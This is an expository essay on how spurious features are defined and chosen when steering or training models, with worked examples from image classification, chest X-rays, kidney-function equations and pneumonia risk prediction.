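# Who decides which features are spurious when steering a model

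## Features, distributions and what steering changes

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in a model's training data, but that the model should not rely on where people are going to use it. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, and most photographs of camels show them on sand. A model trained on these photographs can score well by using the colour of the ground, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Steering a model means changing which features or concepts govern its behaviour, so here it would mean making the model use the animal's shape and ignore the background. Somebody has to decide that the background is the feature to ignore. Nobody disputes that decision for cows, so the example is easy to follow but a little misleading, because in other cases the decision can be disputed.

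The example in this form is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a training method of the same name. Its cows come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For another beach scene, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

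The label is the answer the model has to give, here "cow" or "camel". A feature is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label, such as the animal's outline or the colour of the ground. The training distribution is the process that produced the examples the model learned from, and the target distribution is the process that produces the cases people will use it on. Distribution shift is a difference between the two.

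Beyond the three photographs, Beery and colleagues measured how a classifier's error rate changed at new locations. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, at twenty sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on ten of the sites misidentified 19.06% of the animals in new pictures from those sites and 41.04% at sites not used in training. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, which suggests that scenery caused much of it. However, cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame, so removing the scenery may not account for the whole reduction.

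A shift can change the mix of inputs while the relation between input and label holds, as when a camera starts to send in more pictures taken at night, or it can change the relation itself. The cow example could be either kind, depending on whether we consider the whole photograph or only the background. Anyone who sees the whole photograph will call a cow a cow on any ground, so the relation between photograph and label stays the same. But the relation between background and label changes on the beach. A model that relied on shape alone would keep its accuracy.

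### Why ordinary training picks up the grass

Ordinary training makes no use of the target distribution. Its principle is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and a standard statement of it is by Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, from 1991. The quantity a developer cares about is the risk, meaning the expected loss of the model over every case that the distribution could produce. Nobody knows that distribution, so ERM replaces the risk with the average loss on the $n$ examples at hand,

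$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i)),$$

and picks the function $f$ that makes this average smallest. Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $L$ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Vapnik assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution. His guarantees say how close the training average comes to the risk under that same distribution, and they are silent about any other.

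The formula contains only predictions and labels. It has no term for why a feature predicts the label, so any correlation that lowers the average is worth using. Take a thousand photographs, half of cows and half of camels, with 95% of the animals on their usual ground. The 95% is one of the settings in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), a set of synthetic tests for learning algorithms that includes a numerical version of the cows and camels. Suppose also that the model can so far read the animal's shape correctly in 90% of pictures, whatever the ground (this figure is invented). Going by shape then gives 100 errors, and going by the ground gives 50. The two cues disagree in 140 pictures, and the ground is right in 95 of these and the shape in 45, so the rule with the lowest training error follows the ground whenever the cues conflict. On a target distribution where half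 of the animals stand on the other animal's ground, that rule gets half of the pictures wrong, while shape alone would still get only 10% wrong.

If the model could detect shape perfectly, it would make no training errors using shape alone, and using the grass as well could not improve the result under ERM. In practice the background is often easier to learn. The synthetic test builds this in by scaling the animal's signal down to a hundredth of the background's. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that large networks have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways, but that the usual training procedures favour simple solutions, and a large patch of green is simpler than a cow. Bell and Wang (2024) argue more generally, in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly and developers have only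 limited control over which one training finds.

How much this matters in practice depends on the task. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorted the mistakes of image classifiers on a large public collection of photographs. For the best models of that time, spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the errors on artifacts and were the second-largest source of error in that category. One model classified a picture as a ski when it contained a ski mask and the Alps but no skis.

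### Causes, interventions and identification

People often justify calling the grass spurious by saying that grass does not make an animal a cow. This is a causal claim, and expressing it requires a language beyond that of correlation. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) traces that language to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s combined equations with diagrams to express causal relations. The modern form is the structural equation model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise.

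A model with three variables is enough for most purposes. Picture three points in a row, with an arrow from the first to the second and another from the second to the third. Let the first, $X_1$, be a patient's exposure to some toxin, the second, $Y$, the severity of the resulting illness, and the third, $X_2$, the patient's fever, all measured as distances from their averages. The equations, which Arjovsky and colleagues use without the medical story, are

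$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2,$$

where the $N$ terms are independent, bell-shaped noise. Let $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance 10 and $N_2$ variance 1. A causal parent of a variable is one that appears in the equation producing it. Exposure is the only parent of the illness, and fever is an effect of it.

We can now predict the illness from the other two variables. With exposure alone, the best rule is $\hat{Y} = X_1$, which has a mean squared error of 10. Given plenty of data, ERM learns a rule that puts a weight of 1/11 on exposure and 10/11 on fever, which reduces the error to about 0.91. Fever is by far the more informative variable because it follows the illness with so little noise.

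An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a hospital gives every patient a drug that holds the fever at its average value. The third equation becomes $X_2 \leftarrow 0$, while exposure and illness arise as before. The rule that ERM found now has an error of about 18.3, while the rule that uses exposure alone still has an error of 10. If the hospital had never introduced the drug, a developer who discarded the fever reading would have made the predictions eleven times worse with no benefit.

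The calculation depends on the other equations staying the same. In *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main formal approaches, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail. A treatment may change how patients behave or how somebody records the outcome, and then the equation for the outcome changes too.

If the drawing is right, lowering the fever would not cure the illness, because fever does not appear in the equation for $Y$. But the drawing is an assumption, and with this kind of noise, a model with both arrows reversed, from fever to illness to exposure, can reproduce exactly the same data. In that model, lowering the fever would help. Causal identification means showing that the data and the stated assumptions together determine the answer to a causal question.

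Finding a causal effect usually takes more work than reading an arrow in a causal diagram. Wang and colleagues describe a job-training programme whose participants tend to be better educated and more motivated, and so might have found work anyway. To identify the programme's effect, an analyst compares participants with non-participants of the same education and motivation, then averages the differences over the whole population. The result is the causal effect if nothing unmeasured influences both enrolment and employment, and if every kind of person has some chance of enrolling and some chance of not enrolling. Records of who enrolled and who found work cannot confirm the first condition. Pearl holds that every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some such untestable assumption, and remains sensitive to it however large the sample.

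### Where a person can steer

A person can steer a model through its prompt, its training or its internal activity. An instruction in the prompt, such as one to disregard a job candidate's gender, leaves the model itself unchanged. A person can also change the training data, or the objective that training minimizes, so that the model learns to rely on different features. Steering the internal activity means finding the numbers inside the network that represent a concept while the model runs, and removing or resetting them.

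Experiments on training data show most clearly how much the person steering a model decides which features are unwanted. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. The researchers then began every training example with a line telling the model that it always speaks Spanish, and removed the line for testing. The model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the line was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and used almost none. The researchers' explanation is that the line makes the habit unsurprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general. The questions and answers were identical in both runs, and only the researchers' choice of an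 unwanted habit differed. Spanish and capitals are habits of the output rather than features of the input, but the lesson carries over to features.

Steering through internal activity requires the same kind of choice. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using a set in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced set, the classifier identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time. The researchers broke the underlying language model's activity into components that a person can often interpret, found 67 that mattered to the classifier, inspected each by hand, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task. Switching those off raised accuracy to 88.5%. The training labels fit gender as well as they fit profession, so someone who wanted a gender classifier could have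 started from the same examples and kept the components these researchers removed. In the researchers' view, a signal is a problem if the classifier was not intended to use it, however well it predicts the label.

How reliably a decision is carried out depends on where it is applied. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen job candidates under instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in bare test scenarios. But when the prompt included realistic detail, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The researchers then found the directions in the models' internal activity that separate the groups and reset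 each to its midpoint, which brought the gaps below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The internal edit worked better here, but the researchers had decided beforehand that race and gender should be ignored, and the results don't show whether that decision was right.

All of these methods need some way to decide which features to ignore. A method might infer this from the data, perhaps by comparing data from several sources, as Invariant Risk Minimization does, or derive it from knowledge of what causes what. It can also leave the decision to the user. In *Focus on This, Not That!*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) train models to obey instructions to focus on one named feature and ignore another.

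## What people mean when they call a feature spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither variable causes the other. It may be a coincidence of the sample, which more data will probably remove, or a third variable may cause both. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon tied the idea to an explicit definition of causality, making spuriousness depend on the causal order of the variables in a model. One can check by adding a third variable and seeing whether the relation between the first two persists.

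For linear relations, the check is a formula. Write $r_{XY}$ for the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. What remains of it when we hold a third variable $Z$ fixed is the partial correlation,

$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}},$$

which is zero if $Z$ causes both $X$ and $Y$ and nothing else connects them. Unfortunately, it is also zero in the example of the toxin, where exposure causes an illness and the illness causes a fever. There, exposure correlates with illness at 0.71 and illness with fever at 0.98. The product is 0.69, which is exactly the correlation between exposure and fever. Holding the illness fixed makes that correlation disappear, yet exposure does cause fever, by way of the illness. So before anyone can call a vanishing correlation spurious, they have to know whether $Z$ is a common cause or a step in between, and the correlations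 don't tell them.

A spurious correlation can be useful even when the causal order is clear. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range, which is the difference between high and low water, and the brightness of the night. Neither of these affects the other, so their correlation is spurious by the textbook definition. (They are correlated in the broad sense that very dark and very bright nights both go with large tides, since tides are largest around new moon and full moon.) But the moon's phases are regular, so somebody with a light meter and no tide table could predict the tidal range reasonably well, this year or next. The method would fail if the harbour put up floodlights, because they would change the reading but not the tide. If nobody plans to do that, there is little reason to tell a model to ignore the brightness.

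The textbook definition also leaves out many features that machine-learning researchers call spurious. In a footnote to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) point out that the field has come to use the word for any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. That includes effects of the label, such as a fever when the label is the illness. The illness causes the fever, so their correlation isn't spurious, even though a drug that lowers the fever can break it. For this reason they avoid the word and call such features "environmental". In their model, the label causes two groups of features, and only one group's relation to the label changes between environments. Both groups are effects, so the direction of causation can't explain why one of them is unreliable.

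### What machine-learning papers appeal to

To find out what researchers mean by "spurious", Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. From a random 200 of these, they removed low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those on "shortcut connections", which are a part of some neural networks. That left 49, to which they added 16 highly cited papers from the bibliographies. Each of them read all 65, and then they compared notes and settled on four recurring reasons for objecting to a correlation, which they call pragmatic frames. With an assistant, they screened the other 513 papers and applied the same four frames to the 222 that remained, which brought the final sample to 287.

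| Reason | Which correlations a model should use | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Those that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Those relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Those that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Those a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causality | Those that are causal | 12 | 4% |

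The shares add up to 130% because one paper can give several reasons. Only 4% of the papers define spurious features causally, although the textbook definition is entirely causal. That figure may be slightly too low, because a search for "shortcut" also finds papers that never call anything spurious, but even a large correction would leave causal definitions in a small minority.

Each of the four common reasons for calling a feature spurious depends on a detail that someone has to specify. No useful correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so a researcher who appeals to generalizability has to name a target distribution, and Bell and Wang found that few do. The verdict can also change depending on whether a "natural" shift means photographs from another city or from another continent. Relevance depends on the task. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph labeled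 "tench", a freshwater fish, in which an angler holds up the catch. The categories include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the angler could have been the correct label under a different list.

Human-likeness is hard to use as a standard because people differ. Researchers often want image classifiers to rely on shape rather than texture because people do, but psychologists have found substantial differences in visual perception between societies. Human-likeness is also an odd standard for a medical system whose developers hope it will outperform doctors.

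Of the reasons for calling a feature spurious, harm differs most clearly from the statistical ones. Online abuse targets minority groups more than others, so a model that associates mentions of those groups with abuse has learned something true and stable, but it will also flag innocent posts that contain the word "gay". Researchers also sometimes object to a feature because it is sensitive, without much evidence of harm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to recognize hair colour tend to use gender as well. Researchers treat this as a standard case of a spurious correlation, though Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to significantly harm how people are represented.

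### The marker on the X-ray

All four reasons apply to a small metal marker that technicians place at the corner of a chest X-ray to show which side is which. Bell and Wang describe a model that learned to detect pneumonia from this marker, citing *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). In the original experiment, however, a separate network picked out the marker. The researchers had trained it to recognize which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for the two larger systems. It didn't need the marker to do this. In an average X-ray from one of those systems, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with near certainty.

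The pneumonia model very probably used which hospital an X-ray came from, though nobody knows what clues it used to tell. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance as the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gave 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

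The researchers strengthened the case with a further experiment, using training sets that had the same total amount of pneumonia but divided it differently between the two sources. When each source had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from those sources and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

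Suppose a pneumonia model relies on the marker. By the statistical definition, the correlation is spurious because the hospital explains it, and among patients of one hospital the style of marker would not help predict who is ill. Someone might also object that the marker is irrelevant because it is not part of the lungs. That is a good objection if the task is to report what the X-ray shows. But if the task is to estimate how likely this patient is to have pneumonia, it is relevant that a third of the hospital's X-rays are positive, and the marker is a crude way to identify the hospital.

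The generalizability objection holds for Indiana, but the marker helps with new patients at the same two hospitals as long as the pneumonia rates and the markers don't change. The model also fails on human-likeness, because a radiologist would use the marker only to tell left from right, although doctors do consider a patient's history and circumstances when diagnosing. How much harm the model does depends on how the hospital uses the score. A sick patient at the hospital with little pneumonia gets a lower score than the condition of their lungs warrants, which matters a great deal if nobody else looks at the image and much less if a radiologist reads every one.

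Zech and colleagues also discuss a feature that could hold up at every hospital and still be of little use. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a visible tube is good evidence of the condition. Because the tube is an effect of the condition, it isn't spurious under the textbook definition, and the practice is common enough that a model using the tube might generalize well. But patients who have just arrived in an emergency department don't have a tube yet, so the model could miss those who need the diagnosis. A target distribution therefore has to specify the stage of treatment as well as the hospital.

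### Not causal, not stable, not permitted

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for three claims. Somebody who calls a feature spurious may mean that it does not cause the label, that its relation to the label will not hold where people are going to use the model, or that the model should not use it however well it predicts. One of these claims can be true of a feature when another is false. Night-time brightness does not cause tides, but it predicts them reliably and nobody minds if a model uses it. The link between minority groups and online abuse is stable, but many people would still forbid a model to act on it. The grass behind a cow neither causes the label nor has a stable relation to it, and no one would object if a model ignored it.

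The claims also need different support. The causal claim needs an experiment, or assumptions about what causes what. The stability claim needs a stated target and usually a set of environments to compare. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital or in one year. The claim about permission needs a reason for the ban and somebody entitled to impose it. Measurements can show what the ban makes worse and for whom, but they can't establish that the ban is worth it.

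Of the survey's reasons, generalizability is a claim about stability, and harm is mostly a claim about permission. Relevance and human-likeness are harder to classify and seem to depend partly on the others. For example, people call the grass irrelevant partly because a cow on a beach is still a cow. An instruction to ignore a feature, like those that Lamb, Davies and colleagues train models to follow, can rest on any of the three claims, and its wording may not show which.

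### Race in the kidney equation

In 2021, American kidney specialists had to decide whether an equation for estimating kidney function should be allowed to use race, which did help it predict. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring GFR directly means injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, so in routine care laboratories estimate it (eGFR) from creatinine, a substance in the blood whose level also depends on muscle mass. The standard equation from 2009 used creatinine, age, sex and race. It multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants at the same measured GFR. For example, the factor would raise a Black patient's estimate from 52 to 60. An eGFR that stays below 60 counts as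 chronic kidney disease, so the factor alone could decide the diagnosis.

A laboratory can remove race from the 2009 equation by dropping the race factor, which gives everyone the value for a non-Black patient. Statisticians can also refit the whole equation without race, which changes the other numbers too. The 2021 equation was made this way. Its developers compared the versions with measured GFR in 4,050 people, of whom 579 were Black. The errors below are medians, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

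| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, factor dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, with cystatin C added | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

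For Black participants, the typical error hardly changed in size between the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement, but it changed direction. The new equation was less accurate for everyone else. The gap between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6, and it was 7.6 whichever way the developers removed race. When they changed the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, error moved from one group to the other but the gap stayed the same. So if an equation uses only creatinine, age and sex, its developers have to decide how to divide the error between the groups.

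The developers also projected how the 2021 equation would change diagnoses in the United States. The share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease would rise from 14.3% to 16.3%, or about 600,000 more people. Among other adults it would fall from 11.7% to 10.3%, or about three million fewer. These figures are rough because they apply survey data from 1999–2002 to the 2019 population. The share of participants placed in the correct stage of kidney function fell slightly, from 63.2% to 61.8% for Black participants and from 68.5% to 66.7% for the others.

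Whether this was a good trade depends on which mistakes are worse. If the estimate is too high, the kidneys look healthier than they are and treatment comes late. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) investigates how the race-based calculation delayed Black patients' access to kidney transplants. If the estimate is too low, a patient may get a wrong diagnosis or miss out on a drug that doctors avoid when the kidneys are weak. The 2021 equation lowers Black patients' risk of late treatment but raises their risk of overdiagnosis, and it raises other patients' risk of late treatment.

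The task force that recommended the change, set up by two American kidney organizations, compared the options on six attributes, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists. Only one of the six was performance against measured GFR. Others included the consequences for care and the diversity of the people whose data went into the equation. The final report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022), gives several reasons in its abstract, among them that the equation does not include race and that its possible bad consequences do not fall disproportionately on any one group. In the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*, Cynthia Delgado, who co-chaired the task force, described the approach as one that "balanced social justice with scientific rigor".

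Critics of the race factor often argue that race is a social category and not a biological one. This is reasonable as a causal claim, but it doesn't by itself show that the factor should be removed, because a feature can be predictive without being a cause, as moonlight is for tides. Some evidence suggests the factor was unstable. Research on Black Europeans suggested a smaller factor than the American one, and the 2009 equation, which had been unbiased in the data used to build it, overestimated GFR in Black participants in the new data. However, when the developers adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the equation no longer overestimated it in Black participants and instead underestimated it in everyone else. Removing race also more than doubled the gap in error between the groups in the new data, so race still carried information. The case for removal therefore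 rests mainly on whether using race is permissible, which depends on what it means for a clinic to treat people differently by race and which errors it should try hardest to avoid.

European laboratories made a different choice. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black patients, on the grounds that fewer Black people live in Europe. This in effect drops the factor, which protects accuracy for the majority but leaves Black patients with the largest underestimate in the table. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, includes one study in which the equation without the factor was too low by 12.3 on average.

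Even for a mostly white population, which equation is better depends on the measure of accuracy. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026) tested the 2009 and 2021 equations on 1,167 patients in England with moderate kidney disease, 87% of them white. The 2009 equation came within 30% of the measured value for 90.2% of patients, compared with 88.0% for the 2021 equation. But the 2021 equation had a smaller median error, at 0.4 too low compared with 2.8 too low for the 2009 equation. Only 60 of the patients were Black, and the researchers say more research is needed to find the best equation for Black and South Asian people in England.

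McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems in the United States have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations were still urging a nationwide move to race-free estimates for medication decisions.

A better measurement can narrow the dispute. Cystatin C is a protein in the blood that also reflects kidney function, and estimates based on it do not depend on race or ancestry, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. Adding it to the 2021 equation reduces the gap between the groups from 7.6 to 3.0, about what it was when the creatinine equation included race. The task force recommended using it more. But in England the test costs about £3.80, against £0.43 for creatinine, and it needs careful calibration. Using readings from one manufacturer's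 test, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues found that an equation based on cystatin C alone came within 30% of the measured GFR for only 72.5% of patients. Recalibrating the readings against another manufacturer's test raised this to 89.5%.

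## Why the training data alone cannot say which feature is spurious

The developers of the kidney equations could check them against direct measurements in new patients. Often a developer has only the examples the model learned from, and it would be convenient if studying them closely enough could show which features to distrust. It can't, and the argument is short:

1. More than one rule fits the training data well.
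2. These rules give different answers on other distributions, so which rule does best depends on the target.
3. The training data do not determine which distribution the model will meet next.

Nobody can therefore tell from the training data alone which rule will do best, or which feature it would be a mistake to rely on. This conclusion is about features that are spurious because they are unstable. It is even more obvious for features that people want to forbid, since the reason for the ban is not in the data.

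The first premise holds widely in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples, which are drawn from the training distribution but kept back for testing. They trained models for images, medical scans, text and health records several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The models scored about the same on held-out examples but differed on tests of other conditions. More held-out examples would not have distinguished the models, because those examples would come from the same distribution.

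Sometimes the rule that best fits the training data fails in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctor's judgment, so the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use them. But they would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

### Two bits and two targets

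The smallest example of the problem needs only two features with two values each. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, use it as a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. One feature, $D$, records whether the digit is low or high, and the other, $C$, records its colour. Both also take the values $+1$ and $-1$. In the pooled training data,

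$$P(D = Y) = 0.75, \qquad P(C = Y) = 0.85,$$

and once we know the label, the two features are independent of each other.

In 10,000 examples, we expect both the colour and the digit to match the label in 6,375, only the colour in 2,125, only the digit in 1,125 and neither in 375. When the two disagree, the colour matches the label about two thirds of the time, so ERM relies on the colour, as it relied on the ground behind the cows.

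In one possible target, the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, while the digit agrees with it as often as before. In another, the digit agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Target with colour at 10% | Target with digit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Follow the colour | 85% | 10% | 85% |

The training data are the same for both targets, but colour is spurious for one and the digit is spurious for the other. The percentages describe the whole distribution rather than a sample, so more examples wouldn't change the table.

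Even for the target in the table where colour fails, somebody who knew that the colour would agree with the label only 10% of the time should still use it. They could predict the opposite of what it suggests and be right 90% of the time. Ignoring the colour makes sense for somebody who expects the relation to change but doesn't know how, because following the digit gives 75% whatever the colour does. So whether to ignore the colour depends on both the target and how much a person knows about it.

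A definition that mentions only the training distribution can't distinguish the spurious feature from the other one. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Knowing the colour raises the probability of its label from 50% to 85%, and knowing the digit raises it from 50% to 75%, so both qualify, as would any feature that predicts the label by itself. The method then tests which of these attributes the model relies on, but somebody still has to decide which of them it shouldn't rely on.

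The data cannot break the tie because they fit two opposite causal stories, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN*. In one, a person labels each image by its digit, with 25% errors, and a second person then picks an ink colour that matches the label 85% of the time. In the other, the first person labels by colour, with 15% errors, and the second picks a digit that matches the label 75% of the time. Both stories produce exactly the proportions above. The toxin, the illness and the fever could swap places in the same way. If the second person starts choosing differently, the colour becomes unreliable in the first story and the digit in the second. Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as the features to keep. They prove that, for data of this kind, there is always another process that yields the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different features to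 keep.

Ordinary networks trained on image sets of both versions reached training accuracies of 86.4% and 86.3%. The network got 14.5% of the images right when the colour's agreement with the label fell to 10%, and 80.1% when the digit's agreement fell to 10% instead.

### The patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real case, a project from the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods tested produced readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

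Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, reports that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. Patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

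Whether the model should treat asthma as a sign of lower risk depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. Suppose the hospital wants to forecast how many of next month's pneumonia patients will die, and its doctors will keep treating asthma as they do now. Then asthma does indicate lower risk, and a model that ignored it would forecast less accurately. If the hospital instead uses the prediction to decide whom to admit, the same rule sends home asthma patients, who do well because they are admitted. The two uses have different target distributions because in the second, the model's output changes the care that produced the pattern.

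More records of the same kind would not help. Suppose two hypothetical hospitals put every asthmatic patient in intensive care, where 5% of them die. If the patients had stayed at home, 5% would still have died at one hospital, but 25% at the other. The hospitals' records could be identical, because neither includes an asthmatic patient who stayed at home. Even a few such patients might not reveal the difference, because doctors would presumably have sent home those who looked healthiest.

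So people had to make the repair. Caruana and colleagues say that in a simple model an expert can set the weight on asthma to zero or change it from negative to positive, but the records don't supply the right positive number either. In their own model, trained on data from 14,199 patients of whom 1,542 died, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that early and aggressive care explained those two as well, but wanted to investigate further before editing them. The fitted curves don't show whether a pattern comes from the treatment or the disease.

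The original project gave up some accuracy because of this. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77 on the measure Zech and colleagues used for X-rays. The team still chose logistic regression for patients because, although it had learned the asthma pattern too, they could see the pattern and correct it. The network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody would notice.

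### Does the model's own preference settle it?

A reader could object that a good learning method may tend to learn the right rules. Every learning method has an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the same data, so real models don't end up with one at random.

Models do prefer some features to others when both fit the training data. A recent set of experiments measured these preferences for 37 features of text, including language, tone, the presence of code and whether a passage contains lies. The experimenters trained classifiers on passages in which two features always went together, such as Spanish code and English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. In this case Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, learned to sort by language. A single rating for each feature, like a chess rating, was enough to predict most of the results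 across 1,326 such contests. For fine-tuning, the ratings predicted the winner in 92.4% of the pairs that had been left out when calculating them.

The ratings do not match what people are likely to want. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, ranked near the top, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. In the test of emotional tone against lying, the model grouped an unemotional passage of entirely false sentences with the other unemotional passages. Training a lie detector on that data would have produced an emotion detector.

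The ratings also changed with the training method. The rankings from fine-tuning and from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, had a correlation of only 0.63. When two features were about equally strong, fine-tuning again on the same data sometimes changed which one came out stronger.

A model's preference for one feature isn't evidence that the other is spurious. Suppose two teams train the same model on the same Spanish code and English prose, one to sort texts by language and the other to find code. The model will learn language in both cases, though the second team needs it to learn code. Since its preference is the same for both teams, we can't tell from it which team is using the model. The preference would be evidence only if something connected it to what the users want or to what will stay stable in their target.

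Some researchers take the opposite approach and treat a feature as suspect because the model learns it easily. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for one simple problem, that the standard training algorithm prioritizes the shortcut. But it also describes many existing remedies as resting on "tenuous assumptions", such as that networks learn spurious features faster than others. Lin and colleagues tested EIIL, a method that depends on an assumption of this kind. It starts from an ordinary trained model and works best if that model has relied on the spurious feature. EIIL got 67.2% right on the image set where colour became unreliable, but 17.8% on the set where the digit became unreliable and the ordinary model had relied on the good feature.

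Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) made the same point about examples in a prompt in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave two GPT-3 models 16 labeled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, every example with label 1 was a positive film review and every example with label 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the models on cases where the rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models strongly preferred sentiment to the alternatives. The researchers note that a user could have meant either rule.

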